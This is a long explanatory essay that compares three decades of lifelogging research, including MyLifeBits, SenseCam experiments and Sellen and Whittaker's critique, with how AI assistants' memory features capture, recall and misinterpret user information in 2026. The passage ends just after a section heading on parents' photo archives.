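# What lifelogging research predicts about AI assistants that remember everything about their users

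## Lifelogging and AI assistants with memory

Lifelogging is the practice of automatically recording a broad range of a person's everyday life with cameras, microphones, location sensors or computer logs. Researchers have built lifelogging systems since the early 1990s, and have studied how people store records of their own lives, whether they search them, how far they trust them and when they come to regret them. An AI assistant with memory is a chatbot or agent that stores information about its user, from conversations or sensors, and uses it later. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all do this in late 2026. Lifelogs and assistants' memories are both external records that a person can consult instead of remembering, so three decades of lifelogging research may suggest what to expect from an assistant that remembers everything about its user.

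### From the Memex to MyLifeBits

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush proposed the Memex (from "memory extender"), a kind of desk that would hold all its owner's books, records and correspondence. Bush wanted it to link items the way he thought the mind does when it "snaps instantly to the next that is suggested by the association of thought". In *Save Everything*, the Microsoft group that came closest to building a Memex describes Bush's machine as the ancestor of its own project (Tan, Berry and colleagues, 2007).

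Their project was MyLifeBits, a database that held the life of the computer engineer Gordon Bell. It began as an effort to get rid of paper by scanning it. By 2007 the software was collecting Bell's documents and email, the web pages he visited, his chat sessions and phone calls, audio and video from his office and meetings, his radio and television use, and every keystroke and mouse movement. It sorted these into 25 types of item. Some items were linked automatically, such as two things that happened at the same time, and others were linked by hand, such as a contact and the photographs she appears in. Bell could search the database and view the results as a list, as thumbnails or along a timeline. Each phone call began with a notice that he was recording it.

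The argument for total capture, the aim of recording everything, started from the premise that nobody can tell in advance which parts of a life will matter later. Automatic recording takes no effort, and it costs little, since the group estimated that the storage a dollar could buy was doubling every year. A terabyte would hold more than a gigabyte for every month of an eighty-year life. A bigger record should also be easier to search, because each extra detail gives a person another way to find something. The safe policy, on this argument, is to keep everything. Bell and his colleague Jim Gemmell made this case to a general audience in their 2009 book *Total Recall*.

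Tan and colleagues reported several problems with the policy in practice. The terabyte estimate left out audio and video, and the group soon outgrew it. One member lost months of records when his hard drive failed, and he still went looking for things that were gone. The store held about 30,000 named items in about 1,500 folders when the project began, and finding anything by folder and file name quickly became unwieldy. People were unwilling to label that many items by hand, and could not have done it anyway. The group concluded that good software would have to hide the clutter and do the filing itself. That was only a hope in 2007, but people now give much the same job to language models.

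A log of keystrokes and emails misses whatever happens away from the desk, so the group also used SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck. It has no viewfinder because the wearer doesn't aim it. A fish-eye lens captures nearly everything in front of the wearer, and sensors for light, body heat, temperature and movement trigger a picture when they detect a change. The wearer can also set it to take pictures at fixed intervals, such as every thirty seconds. The images are small and of rather poor quality, and played in sequence they make a jerky film of the day from the wearer's point of view. Its builders first tried it as a memory aid with a woman who had severe amnesia, and psychologists have since used it in experiments.

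Personal information management, a field related to lifelogging, studies how people keep, organise and find again their own files, emails, photos and notes. Its researchers distinguish keeping (deciding what to store) from organising (arranging it so that one can find it again). Lifelogging removes the need to decide what to keep, but users still have to find things later. *Lifelogging As An Extreme Form of Personal Information Management* (Tran, Gurrin and Smeaton, 2024) describes how retrieval improved after MyLifeBits. Early systems let users browse by date. Later ones split the stream into events and let users search by who, what, when and where.

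The better recent systems use embeddings. A model turns each picture and each typed phrase into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it have similar numbers. The user types a phrase and gets the pictures that match best, without anyone having to label them. Developers test these systems every year at the Lifelog Search Challenge, where a person has a limited time to find a particular moment in somebody's life, such as eating an apple before watching television. The person types, filters, marks results as relevant or irrelevant, draws a box on a map and tries again. Even in 2024, with far better tools than Bell had, a person still did the searching.

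### Sellen and Whittaker's critique

In 2010 Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker, who both study how people use computers, published a critique of lifelogging that remains the best map of the subject. They complained that builders had put their effort into capture and retrieval and had seldom said what a complete record was for. Total-capture systems had few users, and many of those few had a stake in the technology. Sellen and Whittaker set out five things that a record of one's life could support:

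- **Recollecting** is mentally reliving a particular experience, for instance to retrace one's steps to a lost set of keys or to recall where one met somebody.
- **Reminiscing** is reliving the past for its own sake, alone or in company, as people do with a photo album.
- **Retrieving** is finding a particular document, email or web page. It may draw on a recollection (where was I when I wrote it?) or only on a guess at the words it contains.
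- **Reflecting** is looking over one's past for patterns, such as how active one has been, or seeing an old episode in a new light.
- **Remembering intentions** is what psychologists call prospective memory: remembering to do something at the right time or place in the future, such as taking a pill or turning up for an appointment.

Most lifelogging projects aimed to support recollection and retrieval, though their designers usually didn't state this goal. Sellen and Whittaker drew four lessons for improving on these projects.

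Sellen and Whittaker argued for selectivity over total capture. No system can record everything, so designers have to choose what to capture, and an indiscriminate archive burdens whoever has to maintain and search it. They argued that designers should start with the places where human memory is weak. A leading example was prospective memory, since people have more trouble remembering what they mean to do than what they have done, yet almost every lifelog focused on the past. They also pointed out that people sometimes want to forget, which total capture doesn't allow for.

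Their next lesson was that a lifelog supplies retrieval cues, which prompt memories, and does not capture experience itself. A photograph of lunch with friends may bring the lunch back, or it may only lead the person looking at it to conclude that she must have been there. Psychologists distinguish recollecting, which is re-experiencing a past event, from knowing, which is inferring or being sure that it happened. Places, people and events prompt memories better than dates do, which is a problem for lifelogs that offered a timeline. For remembering intentions, the timing of the cue matters most.

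People use memory for different purposes, and no single design will serve them all. A system for recollecting past experiences should be built around images, while one for retrieving information needs fast search and good descriptive data. A system for reminiscing should make sharing easy, and one for reflecting should offer summaries and unfamiliar views of the data. A system for remembering intentions needs to prompt the user at the right time. Builders who don't know which of these purposes they are designing for can't tell whether they have succeeded.

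The last lesson was synergy in place of substitution, meaning that a record should support memory where it is weak, because people won't stop relying on their own memory altogether. Many times a day, people choose between looking something up and trying to remember it. The choice depends on how good they believe their memory is, which is called metamemory, and on how quick the record is to use. People who feel sure they remember won't check a record, even an accurate one, and people will settle for a less accurate source if it is faster.

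Sellen and Whittaker, who make a case against lifelogging, set privacy aside as too large a topic for their article. Tan and colleagues, who argue for lifelogging, had already left most of the topic to another chapter of their book, though they predicted that "everyone will have something recorded that they would prefer to keep private". Both groups ask mainly whether the record is useful to its owner. Neither says much about bystanders, the people whom somebody else's device records or whose details end up in somebody else's memory store.

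### How an assistant's memory works in late 2026

The companies that make AI assistants have come to talk somewhat like Bell. Gaertner (2026) traces this change in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how these companies advertise memory. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it promised that the feature "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking forward to systems that "get to know you over your life", and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, had written that his company's assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are".

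In its sources, the typical AI assistant of 2026 resembles MyLifeBits much more than SenseCam. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists ChatGPT's sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and the user's search history if the user connects them. Claude draws on chats and on the tasks that people give to Cowork, its agent for office work. Sensors play a smaller part so far. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve pairs of smart glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026. Nearly all have a camera, microphones and a link to an AI model in the cloud, but the paper still lists lifelong personal memory among the open problems.

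Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, a test of assistants' memory, divide what happens next into four stages: capture, update, recall and answer. In capture, a model reads the latest conversation and writes short, self-contained entries about whatever seems worth keeping. In update, it reconciles these with what it already holds. Leaving aside a final step that merges duplicates, they write the result as

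B_t = [(B_{t−1} ∪ C_t) \ L_t] ∪ A_t

Here B_t, the bank of memories after conversation t, consists of the old bank B_{t−1} plus the newly captured entries C_t, minus the entries L_t that the update deletes, plus the entries A_t that it adds. If a user who was planning a June wedding mentions that it is now in September, the June entry belongs in L_t and a September entry in A_t. The hard part is choosing C_t, L_t and A_t, because each depends on a model's judgement about what matters and what has expired.

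OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions in how they store the results. ChatGPT began in 2024 with a list of separate memories, saved mostly when the user told it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that these went stale and that anything nobody had asked ChatGPT to save was lost. So in April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes a picture of the user from many past chats. A version released in June 2026 builds the whole memory this way and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. In OpenAI's tests, reported by Windows Report in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the new version scored 82.8% on recalling facts, up from 67.9% in 2025, which leaves about one fact in six unrecalled. It scored 75.1%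 on staying accurate over time, up from 52.2%.

Claude used to work from a summary of the user's chats that it refreshed every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it now saves separate topics during the conversation. Each topic is a short file that the user can open and edit.

The next step is recall. A model can use only the text in its context window, the working space that holds the current conversation and whatever the system places beside it. A short profile fits easily, but a user's mail and photos often exceed the window by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of its own system, which puts Gemini 3's window at a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google therefore uses what it calls context packing. The model searches the connected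 apps and brings only the relevant pieces into the window. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent email for the booking and past restaurant reservations for clues to the user's taste, then combines the two. Claude likewise searches old chats and shows the user that it is doing so. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when that seems likely to improve the reply.

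In the answer stage, the model writes its reply with the retrieved items in its context. Memory can also have an effect earlier, because ChatGPT may use what it has stored about a person to word a web search, such as by adding a diet or home town to a query about restaurants. Memory can therefore influence which pages the model reads, and the user is unlikely to notice this.

Users can inspect some of this. ChatGPT shows a memory summary and sometimes a list of sources under a reply. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not include every factor behind an answer. Google says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the personal information it used. Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears in its list of topics. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user switches them on, and it never stores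 information such as criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

Deleting a fact is harder than inspecting it, because the same fact can be stored in several places. A user who deletes only a chat could easily be wrong about what remains. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes a fact less likely to come up but does not delete it. Removing it requires deleting the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that repeats it, and disconnecting any app that contains it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the chats and disconnect the app, since either one can supply the information again. With Claude's older summaries, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory, but under the present design the memories remain until the user deletes them too.

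### Where an assistant differs from a lifelog

All five of Sellen and Whittaker's uses are things a person does with a record, but much of what an assistant does with its memory doesn't require anyone to remember anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT recommends a part that fits the camera, housing and flashes the diver mentioned in earlier chats. The diver doesn't recollect or retrieve anything. This is cognitive offloading, the use of an external record or tool to reduce the mental work of a task, and it is so complete here that the user may not notice there was anything to remember. Lifelogging experiments that test how well people remember afterwards therefore measure something the assistant's makers may not be trying to improve.

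The assistant also does the searching. Bell had to think of a query, look through the results and try another, whereas Gemini searches a person's mail by itself and returns the name of a restaurant. This saves the user most of the work, but it also removes some incidental benefits of searching. Someone who scrolls through old messages to find a booking sees the messages around it, and may notice that a later one cancelled the trip.

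The most consequential change is probably that assistants interpret what they record. MyLifeBits stored a receipt as a receipt, while an assistant may store an inferred memory, which is a conclusion the system drew about the user rather than something the user said. Gaertner describes such a record as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Venkatachary gives an unusually frank list of how Gemini's conclusions go wrong. A man buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday, and Gemini offers him heavy metal concerts. Someone returns a book the day after buying it, and Gemini recommends the sequel. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has since left. Corrections do not always last, so a user who mentions not usually eating steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Lifelogs mostly failed by having gaps, like the months lost to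 that hard drive, but an assistant can be wrong about a user even when it has every document.

Such mistakes matter more once the assistant acts. Anthropic has combined its chatbot's memory with Cowork's, and its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of Claude drafting an update for the user's manager, using remembered details about who she is and how she likes updates written. *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini Spark turns a spoken request into a task of several steps. With a lifelog, a person always had to act on the record, whereas these assistants can put a mistake about the user into a message or a booking before anyone has looked at it.

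Assistants can also bring up stored material that the user did not ask for. This unprompted recall has precedents in lifelogging research. The Remembrance Agent, a wearable system of the 1990s, showed its wearers old notes based on where they were, who was nearby and what they were writing. MyLifeBits had a screensaver that showed random photos and clips. These were small experiments, but unprompted recall is now a feature of consumer products. Google's Gemini began to draw proactively on Gmail, Search, Photos and YouTube in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches*, 2026). Its Daily Brief, which uses the user's calendar and past chats (Hawkins, *Google Just Made This Premium Gemini Feature Free For Everyone*, 2026), followed in May and became free in the United States in September (Li, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*,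 2026). A calendar digest is at least aimed at prospective memory, where Sellen and Whittaker thought people needed help.

Finally, a company usually holds the assistant's memory. Tan and colleagues wrote that security was of little concern for an archive on a stand-alone computer, since locking a hard drive is not difficult. They foresaw trouble once people connected such archives to a network, and an assistant's memory is on a network from the start. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. Google does not train Gemini directly on a person's inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that went into them. Some of the inbox's contents can therefore reach the training data indirectly. A large company is less likely than Bell's colleague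 to lose everything to one broken disk, but the owner of a lifelog could at least be sure that the system served no one else.

### A test for the old findings

Given these differences, lifelogging results should be neither applied directly to assistants nor dismissed. A finding that arose because searching was slow and laborious should weaken once a model does the searching. One that arose from how people remember, trust and relate to others should hold, because people have not changed much since 2010.

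Some lifelogging findings should apply to AI assistants because they don't depend on how hard the record is to search. A photograph can convince people that they attended a lunch they don't recollect, however long the photograph took to find. If anything, an assistant that states the conclusion outright ("you had lunch with them in March") makes it easier to know about an event without recollecting it. Bystanders who dislike being on somebody else's record also have no reason to mind less because the record is easier to search.

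People make little use of their digital archives, and it is unclear whether an assistant with memory would change that. If the reason is that search is tedious, an assistant should make a large difference. Sellen and Whittaker were not persuaded by that explanation, because people made little use of recorded meetings and lectures even with sophisticated search tools, and better desktop search had not consistently led people to search more. Perhaps most of what people keep is not worth going back to. But all those tools required someone to decide to look, whereas an assistant can bring up old material without being asked, so the evidence from 2010 cannot settle the question.

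Some findings also lead to the opposite prediction for assistants, even though the psychology is the same. People prefer a quick source to an accurate one, and they consult a record when that is easier than thinking. In 2010 this kept people from using their lifelogs, because their own memory was nearly always quicker. Asking an assistant now takes a few seconds, and sometimes it gives the answer before the user asks. The same preference should now lead people to consult the assistant, even when their own memory is right and the assistant is wrong.

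## Experiments on whether records help people remember

Advocates of total capture assume that a record of a day will help its owner remember it. Few researchers had tested this before 2007. In a 1991 study, three people recalled more of their days at the office with an automatic text diary, and still more with video. In a later study, seven people who had spent a day at a festival remembered more detail from photographs than from sounds or objects. The other evidence was mostly anecdotal. Sellen, Fogg and colleagues set out to provide better evidence in their 2007 paper, *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* Abigail Sellen, the lead author, later co-wrote the 2010 critique of lifelogging, and the camera she was testing came from her own laboratory at Microsoft.

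### The SenseCam experiment of 2007

Nineteen undergraduates wore SenseCam from ten in the morning until six in the evening on two consecutive days. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day. The researchers also asked the students to take at least 40 pictures by pressing a button, as if keeping a visual journal. Two days without the camera, one before and one after, served as controls. Each student took one test after about three days and another after about ten, and each test covered one camera day and one control day.

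In a test, the student had two minutes to write down everything she could remember about half of the day, including what happened, where, when and with whom. She then put ten jumbled pictures in the order she thought the camera had taken them, and had two more minutes to add to her account. The pictures were her own for a camera day and came from another student in the study for a control day. People usually add something on a second try anyway, and the researchers used the other student's pictures to measure how much.

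The students marked each event as remembered, known or guessed. An event counted as known if the student only inferred it, for example that a music lesson must have happened because it always falls on a Tuesday. Sellen and colleagues scored remembering and knowing separately because lifelogging's supporters promise both, though someone looking for lost keys only needs to know where they are, not to remember putting them there.

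SenseCam pictures can lead people to recollect an event or only to know what must have happened. Laursen's *A Memorable Device* describes how the psychologist Chris Moulin looked through pictures of a walk he had taken six months earlier and suddenly remembered the song that had been playing on his iPod, though nothing in the picture indicated it. *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory*, by Silva, Pinho and colleagues, quotes a participant in a different experiment who worked out that she must have been walking to a Spanish or German class, because the angle of a tree ruled out noon. She was probably right, but she gave no sign of remembering the walk.

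Early results suggested that three and ten days were too close together to show much forgetting. Sellen and colleagues therefore called back as many students as they could four months after the camera days. Ten came, and the recall figures in the paper are for those ten.

The students recollected more additional events after viewing their own pictures than after viewing somebody else's. Silva and colleagues put the difference at about two events on average. These extra recollections seemed to decline over the four months at about the same rate as ordinary memory. If so, a student who looked at her pictures after four months would remember more than she would without them, but less than if she had looked after three days. This conclusion rests on two roughly parallel lines on a graph. The decline over time just missed statistical significance, and Sellen and colleagues call their interpretation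 a conjecture.

Knowing held up better. The students could work out as much from their own pictures after four months as after three days, but they added less as time passed when they saw another student's pictures. The advantage of having one's own pictures therefore grew. Averaged over all three intervals, however, that advantage also just missed significance, and Silva and colleagues concluded from the same data that the pictures had no clear effect on knowing. The pattern is plausible, since a photograph of a lecture hall contains the same information however old it is, but ten students are too few to establish it.

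The camera's automatic pictures prompted more recollection than the ones the students chose to take. Sellen and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people usually remember material better when they produce it themselves. The researchers suggest that people photograph moments they would remember anyway, so those pictures add little. The camera also had no viewfinder, which may have spoiled some of the chosen shots.

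This is some of the best experimental support for recording automatically. It is weaker support for keeping everything, because the students saw only pictures that software had selected, ten at a time. The software chose pictures that were clear, contained faces and differed in colour from the rest. Automatic capture worked when followed by automatic selection, a combination closer to what an AI assistant does than to browsing a complete archive.

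Wearing the camera made the day itself more memorable, a flaw in the experiment that Sellen and colleagues found interesting. Before seeing any pictures, the students remembered more about camera days than control days, and after four months they remembered almost nothing of the control days. People had commented on the odd device around the students' necks, and funny things had happened while they took photographs. This effect complicates the main result, because pictures may help people recall more of a day that was memorable to begin with. The researchers recommend that future participants wear the camera on control days too. People who wear smart glasses every day would presumably lose the benefit of novelty.

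Sellen's later summaries of the experiment are starker than the 2007 paper. The 2010 critique puts more weight on the fading of recollection than data from ten students can support. *Socio-technical lifelogging* (Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues, 2012), which Sellen co-wrote, cites the experiment as showing that simple image lifelogs "do not improve everyday recall in the long term". That result is not in the 2007 paper, which found that pictures helped overall, with no evidence that the help differed between three days and four months.

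### Whole lifelogs and one-minute summaries

In *Now let me see where I was* (Kalnikaite, Sellen and colleagues, 2010), eighteen people wore SenseCam for two weeks and collected about 4,000 pictures a day. Two months later, the researchers asked them what they had done, where they had gone and whom they had met on one of those days. The participants could browse that day's pictures, rather than a small selection, for as long as they liked.

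In this kind of test, someone can look at a picture of a café and report having been to a café without remembering the visit. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the researchers corrected for such guesses and found no reliable gain over unaided memory. The average score was 0.46 with the pictures and 0.32 without, a difference that chance could easily produce among eighteen people. Participants complained that there were too many pictures and that they could not make sense of a day from thousands of fragments.

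Silva and colleagues nonetheless later listed this experiment among the studies in which pictures improved the memory of healthy people. The disagreement is probably about what counts as an improvement. Lifelogs look useful if inferring an event from a picture counts, but much less useful if only recollecting it does. An assistant that reports what its user did last March would do well by the first standard even if the user remembered none of it.

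Kalnikaite and colleagues also added location data to the pictures. Pictures brought back detailed memories that resembled recollection, while locations helped people infer what they must have been doing by reconstructing their habits. According to Silva and colleagues, pictures and locations together prompted more memories than pictures alone, but pictures were better than locations at producing recollection. Most of what a typical assistant holds, such as bookings, messages and calendar entries, seems closer to the location data. These records show where somebody was supposed to be and when, which is a good basis for inference.

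If the trouble with lifelogs is their volume, a summary should help. In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) tested a daily summary called a "daily memory pill". Eleven people, mostly in their twenties, wore a clip-on camera for a month. Each night, software grouped the day's pictures into events and chose up to three from each to make a film lasting less than a minute. Participants watched the film once, the next day, for only half of the days, so the researchers could compare each person's memory of days with and without a film.

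Once a week, participants came to the laboratory and listed as many events from the past six days as they could in four minutes. They gave a start and end time for each event, then looked for a picture of it among around 7,000 photographs on a wall of six large screens. A program compared the recalled times with the picture's time stamp. The researchers never saw what participants had written or photographed.

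Participants recalled about as many events from days with a film as from days without, and dated them about as accurately. Elagroudy and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For the number of events recalled, the data were about 2.5 times as likely if the films had no effect as if they had one. For dating accuracy, the ratio was about 1.7. Ratios this small are conventionally called "anecdotal" evidence, so the results favour no effect but don't establish it. The evidence was somewhat stronger against a feared side effect, that people would remember the events in the film at the expense of everything else.

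When their recall of events' times was checked against time stamps, the participants had overrated their accuracy in 75% of cases and underrated it in under 3%. This overconfidence is less worrying because an answer with the right day but the wrong hour counted as only half correct, and the test did not check whether the events had happened. The participants were also more confident about correct times than wrong ones, with average ratings of 76 and 57 out of 100. Still, watching films of their own days for a month did not make their confidence more realistic.

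The failure has several possible causes. Participants saw each film only once, and not until after a night's sleep, which helps consolidate new memories. A camera clipped to a shirt also moves around, and some participants could not tell what a picture showed or whether it was theirs. Poor selection seems a less likely cause, since the chosen pictures related to about half the events people recalled. When asked how they would rather look back over a week, none of the eleven participants chose the films, and seven preferred the wall of screens.

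### Looking at the moment of recall

Psychologists have got more encouraging results by staging events, so that they know what there was to remember. *Memory for staged events*, by Mair, Poirier and Conway, reports two experiments in which younger and older adults wore a SenseCam while they moved through a series of rooms and did unusual tasks in each. They came back two weeks later to describe what had happened.

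In the first experiment, participants named flags, answered general-knowledge questions and solved puzzles in three colour-coded rooms. At the second session they wrote down all they could remember, then looked at the pictures from two of the rooms and spent a few minutes thinking about the third without pictures. They then wrote down everything they could remember again. Looking at the pictures added between seven and eight new details per room, and thinking added three or four. Shuffling the pictures made no difference. Errors did not rise reliably.

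Some of those details could have come straight from the pictures, so Mair and colleagues counted again without the visual details, and most of the advantage disappeared. They designed the second experiment around things a camera doesn't capture. Participants tasted chocolate, matched criminals' faces to their crimes and told each other two truths and a lie. The pictures raised recall of non-visual details from about 19 to 28, which is good evidence that they helped people remember the event itself. One weakness is that every participant described the room without pictures first and the room with pictures second, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

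Older adults remembered less than younger adults in both experiments, and the pictures helped both groups about equally, so the gap between them remained. In the second experiment, older adults with pictures recalled nearly as many non-visual details as younger adults without them (20 compared with 25).

Differences in timing partly reconcile these results with the negative ones. Mair's participants looked at their pictures just before they described the event, as Sellen's students did. Elagroudy's participants watched the film and then had to remember without it, up to several days later. There was also a delay in a 2014 experiment by Seamon and colleagues, which both Silva and colleagues and Mair and colleagues discuss. In that experiment, 144 young adults performed unusual actions on a walk around a campus, reviewed the walk within minutes and took a memory test a week later. Those who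 reviewed SenseCam pictures did no better than those who read written prompts or just tried to recall the walk.

For healthy people, then, pictures seem to work as cues at the moment of remembering, while a single earlier viewing does little to strengthen the memory itself. Sellen and Whittaker argued roughly this in 2010. It suggests that an assistant that finds the right photograph when its user is trying to remember something should help more than one that sends a digest every evening. But earlier viewing can sometimes affect memory. After a museum tour, people who had reviewed pictures recognised more of what they had seen, but also falsely recognised more related things that they had not seen.

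Even a well-timed picture may not bring back much of an ordinary life. Silva and colleagues describe a healthy man, known as CG, who had worn SenseCam every day for two and a half years and had come as close to total capture as almost anyone. Researchers divided his more than 2.5 million pictures into 29,301 events and showed him 50 of these events, chosen at random. He recollected seven (14%). This is one man, and nobody has published the case in full.

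### Mrs B and other people with memory loss

The most striking successes have been with patients. In 2004 the neuropsychologists Narinder Kapur and Emma Berry lent a SenseCam to Mrs B, an elderly woman with brain damage from an infection. She normally forgot events within three to five days. When she kept a diary and reviewed it periodically, she remembered events for about two weeks. When she regularly reviewed SenseCam pictures instead, Laursen reports, she recalled more detail and remembered events for months after she stopped looking at the pictures.

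She also seemed to remember the events themselves, not only the pictures. The start of a sequence would bring the rest "flooding back", and her husband confirmed that she could describe things the camera had not caught. In a follow-up brain-scanning study, she recognised about 90% of the pictures from an event she had reviewed in pictures, and about 50% from one she had reviewed in her diary. This test was unfair to the diary, because reviewing pictures had let her practise on the kind of material being tested. The scans are more informative, and showed that brain regions associated with autobiographical memory were more active when she recalled the events she had reviewed in pictures.

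Researchers at the same hospital then followed five more patients for nearly three years. Every other day for two weeks, each patient reviewed a diary of one event and SenseCam pictures of another, and the team tested their memory of both events for up to three months. In the preliminary results, the pictures helped the patients' memory more than the diary did. Other researchers have reported benefits in people with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease, a brain tumour and alcohol-related memory loss.

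Silva and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of wearable cameras and memory, in healthy people as well as patients. Eleven were case studies. Most had fewer than 20 participants, sometimes only one, and many had no control group. Nearly all tested people on things the pictures might have shown. Few measured recollection, and hardly any measured whether patients' daily lives improved. The reviewers judged the evidence that cameras restore recollection to be "weak, though positive".

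Two of the case studies suggest that reviewing pictures can work by teaching people facts about their past. A child with amnesia who had toured a university campus could say, when he saw the right picture, that it showed the longest corridor in Europe and that he had been there. He had learned this as a fact, the way people learn the name of a capital city. He had also learned from his pictures that he had visited a place with striking columns, and he then began to claim, falsely, that he had been to other places with columns.

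Silva and colleagues use an older theory of memory to explain why regular review might help such patients when healthy people gain so little from a daily film. According to this theory, brain damage often spares the memory of an event but impairs the ability to search for it, so the person cannot recall it unaided. A picture gives these patients cues they cannot produce themselves, but only duplicates the cues that healthy people can usually supply on their own (it was a Tuesday, so I must have had lunch with Mark).

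The amount of practice also differs. Patients at Mrs B's hospital went over the same event every other day for two weeks, while Elagroudy's participants saw each film once. Repetition is among the most reliable ways to learn, and no trial described here gave healthy people the same schedule. Patients also have more to gain, because someone who forgets whole days within a week benefits from almost any record, even if she only learns from it what happened.

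Mair's older participants benefited no more than the younger ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that people with weaker memories gain more. Normal ageing may be too mild for the difference to show. But we can't assume that people with ordinary forgetfulness would benefit as Mrs B did, even to a lesser degree.

### Memory aids built on language models

SenseCam gave people cues to help them remember, while the newer aids mostly give them answers. A man who asks his phone what dose his doctor mentioned may get the information he needs, but that doesn't show whether his memory has improved. Trials of these aids therefore need to measure whether the answer was right separately from whether the person remembers more, but they have often measured something else.

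Memoro (2024) listens to conversations through an audio wearable and gives short answers when asked, or unprompted when it infers that the wearer has forgotten something. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) report in *REMORA* that Memoro raised people's confidence in their recall without harming the conversation. But confidence is a poor measure of how much people remember, as Elagroudy's participants showed. People wearing such a device may reasonably feel confident because they can rely on the assistant rather than their own memory.

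*AR Secretary Agent* (El Haddad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing memory. Twelve people listened to four three-minute speeches, then wrote down the speakers' names and what each had said. A third of the participants did not know a test was coming, a third had been told to remember as much as possible, and a third took notes on their phones. The participants then learned to use glasses that recorded speeches. They received AI summaries of four or five sentences and wrote down anything else the summaries reminded them of.

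Asking participants for details beyond the summary is a sensible way to use it as a retrieval cue, because the details they add measure their own memory rather than the software's records. However, the comparison groups had only four people each, so one person with an unusually good memory could change the result.

REMORA is a voice assistant for people with memory problems, and it runs on an ordinary phone or in a browser. It transcribes conversations, extracts tasks, names, appointments and the places where people put things, and answers questions with a link to the conversation the answer came from. It is meant to decline if no record supports an answer. Declining matters more here than elsewhere because, as Jawaid and colleagues explain, a fluent invention is "not a degraded answer but a corrupted memory" for a user who has no independent way to check it.

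Jawaid and colleagues piloted a memory aid with ten people who reported memory difficulties. The system recorded a short scripted conversation, and each participant later asked it for a detail. Direct questions usually brought up the right record, and participants found short answers easier to use than long ones. The pilot did not measure how much participants remembered without the system, and Jawaid and colleagues do not report how often it answered correctly or how often it declined to answer when it should have. The pilot shows that people who report memory difficulties can learn to use such an aid after a brief explanation.

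Jawaid and colleagues did measure transcription accuracy. The system got about 6% of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading aloud, and about 10% when they added a slight echo, like that of an ordinary room. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. Readers can see that something is missing when a transcript has a gap, but they may not notice a wrong word in a fluent sentence, which the system can then store, retrieve and cite as evidence. SenseCam's blurry pictures were hard to interpret, but they didn't introduce plausible false details, such as a wrong dose.

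Language models could also help people remember for themselves. *MemoCue* (2025) describes an agent that asks users questions to prompt their own recall. The paper cites a 2022 trial in which a smartphone intervention improved older adults' memory for real events, so the approach is plausible. It takes more effort from the user than getting a direct answer would.

### What ten people and four months can show

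Mrs B's memories lasted days without help, two weeks with a diary and months with pictures. A change that large from her own earlier performance is hard to attribute to chance. The study was small, so it shows that such an improvement is possible, but not how many other patients would do as well.

Small studies are much worse at showing that something does not work than at showing that it does. By a standard calculation, an experiment that tests ten people under both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if about five people in six gain from it. With eighteen people, about three in four must gain. Elagroudy and colleagues, and Kalnikaite and colleagues before them, could easily have missed a modest benefit. Small studies that do find a benefit also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so the gain of two events in the 2007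 experiment is probably an overestimate. Seamon's null result deserves more weight than the others because it came from 144 people, but it concerns only a single review soon after the event.

Experiments with short intervals could overstate or understate how much records help over longer periods. After three days, people still remember most of what matters to them, so a record adds little. After ten years, they may have no memory left for a picture to revive, though they can still use the picture to infer something about what happened. Records may help recollection most somewhere in between, but experiments that stop at four months cannot show when, and assistants are likely to keep records for much longer.

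Only the studies of Mrs B and the five later patients at her hospital were designed to test whether a benefit lasted for months after people stopped using the record. To find out whether an assistant strengthens its users' memories or only substitutes for them, researchers would have to take the assistant away for a while and ask users about the same events again.

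## Studies of how people use their own archives

In the SenseCam experiments, researchers showed people the pictures. Outside the laboratory, a person has to want an old record, remember that it exists and then find it. Researchers in personal information management study these steps with things people already own. Some ask people to find something on their own computers, and watch them do it. Others ask for a tour of the home, or log what people open over weeks or months.

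Each method of studying archive use has limits. When a researcher asks people to find a photograph, the result shows whether they can find it, but not whether they would have looked for it unprompted. Logs record what people opened and omit anything they wanted but never looked for. Some studies ask people how often they search, which few people can answer accurately.

### Parents looking for family photographs

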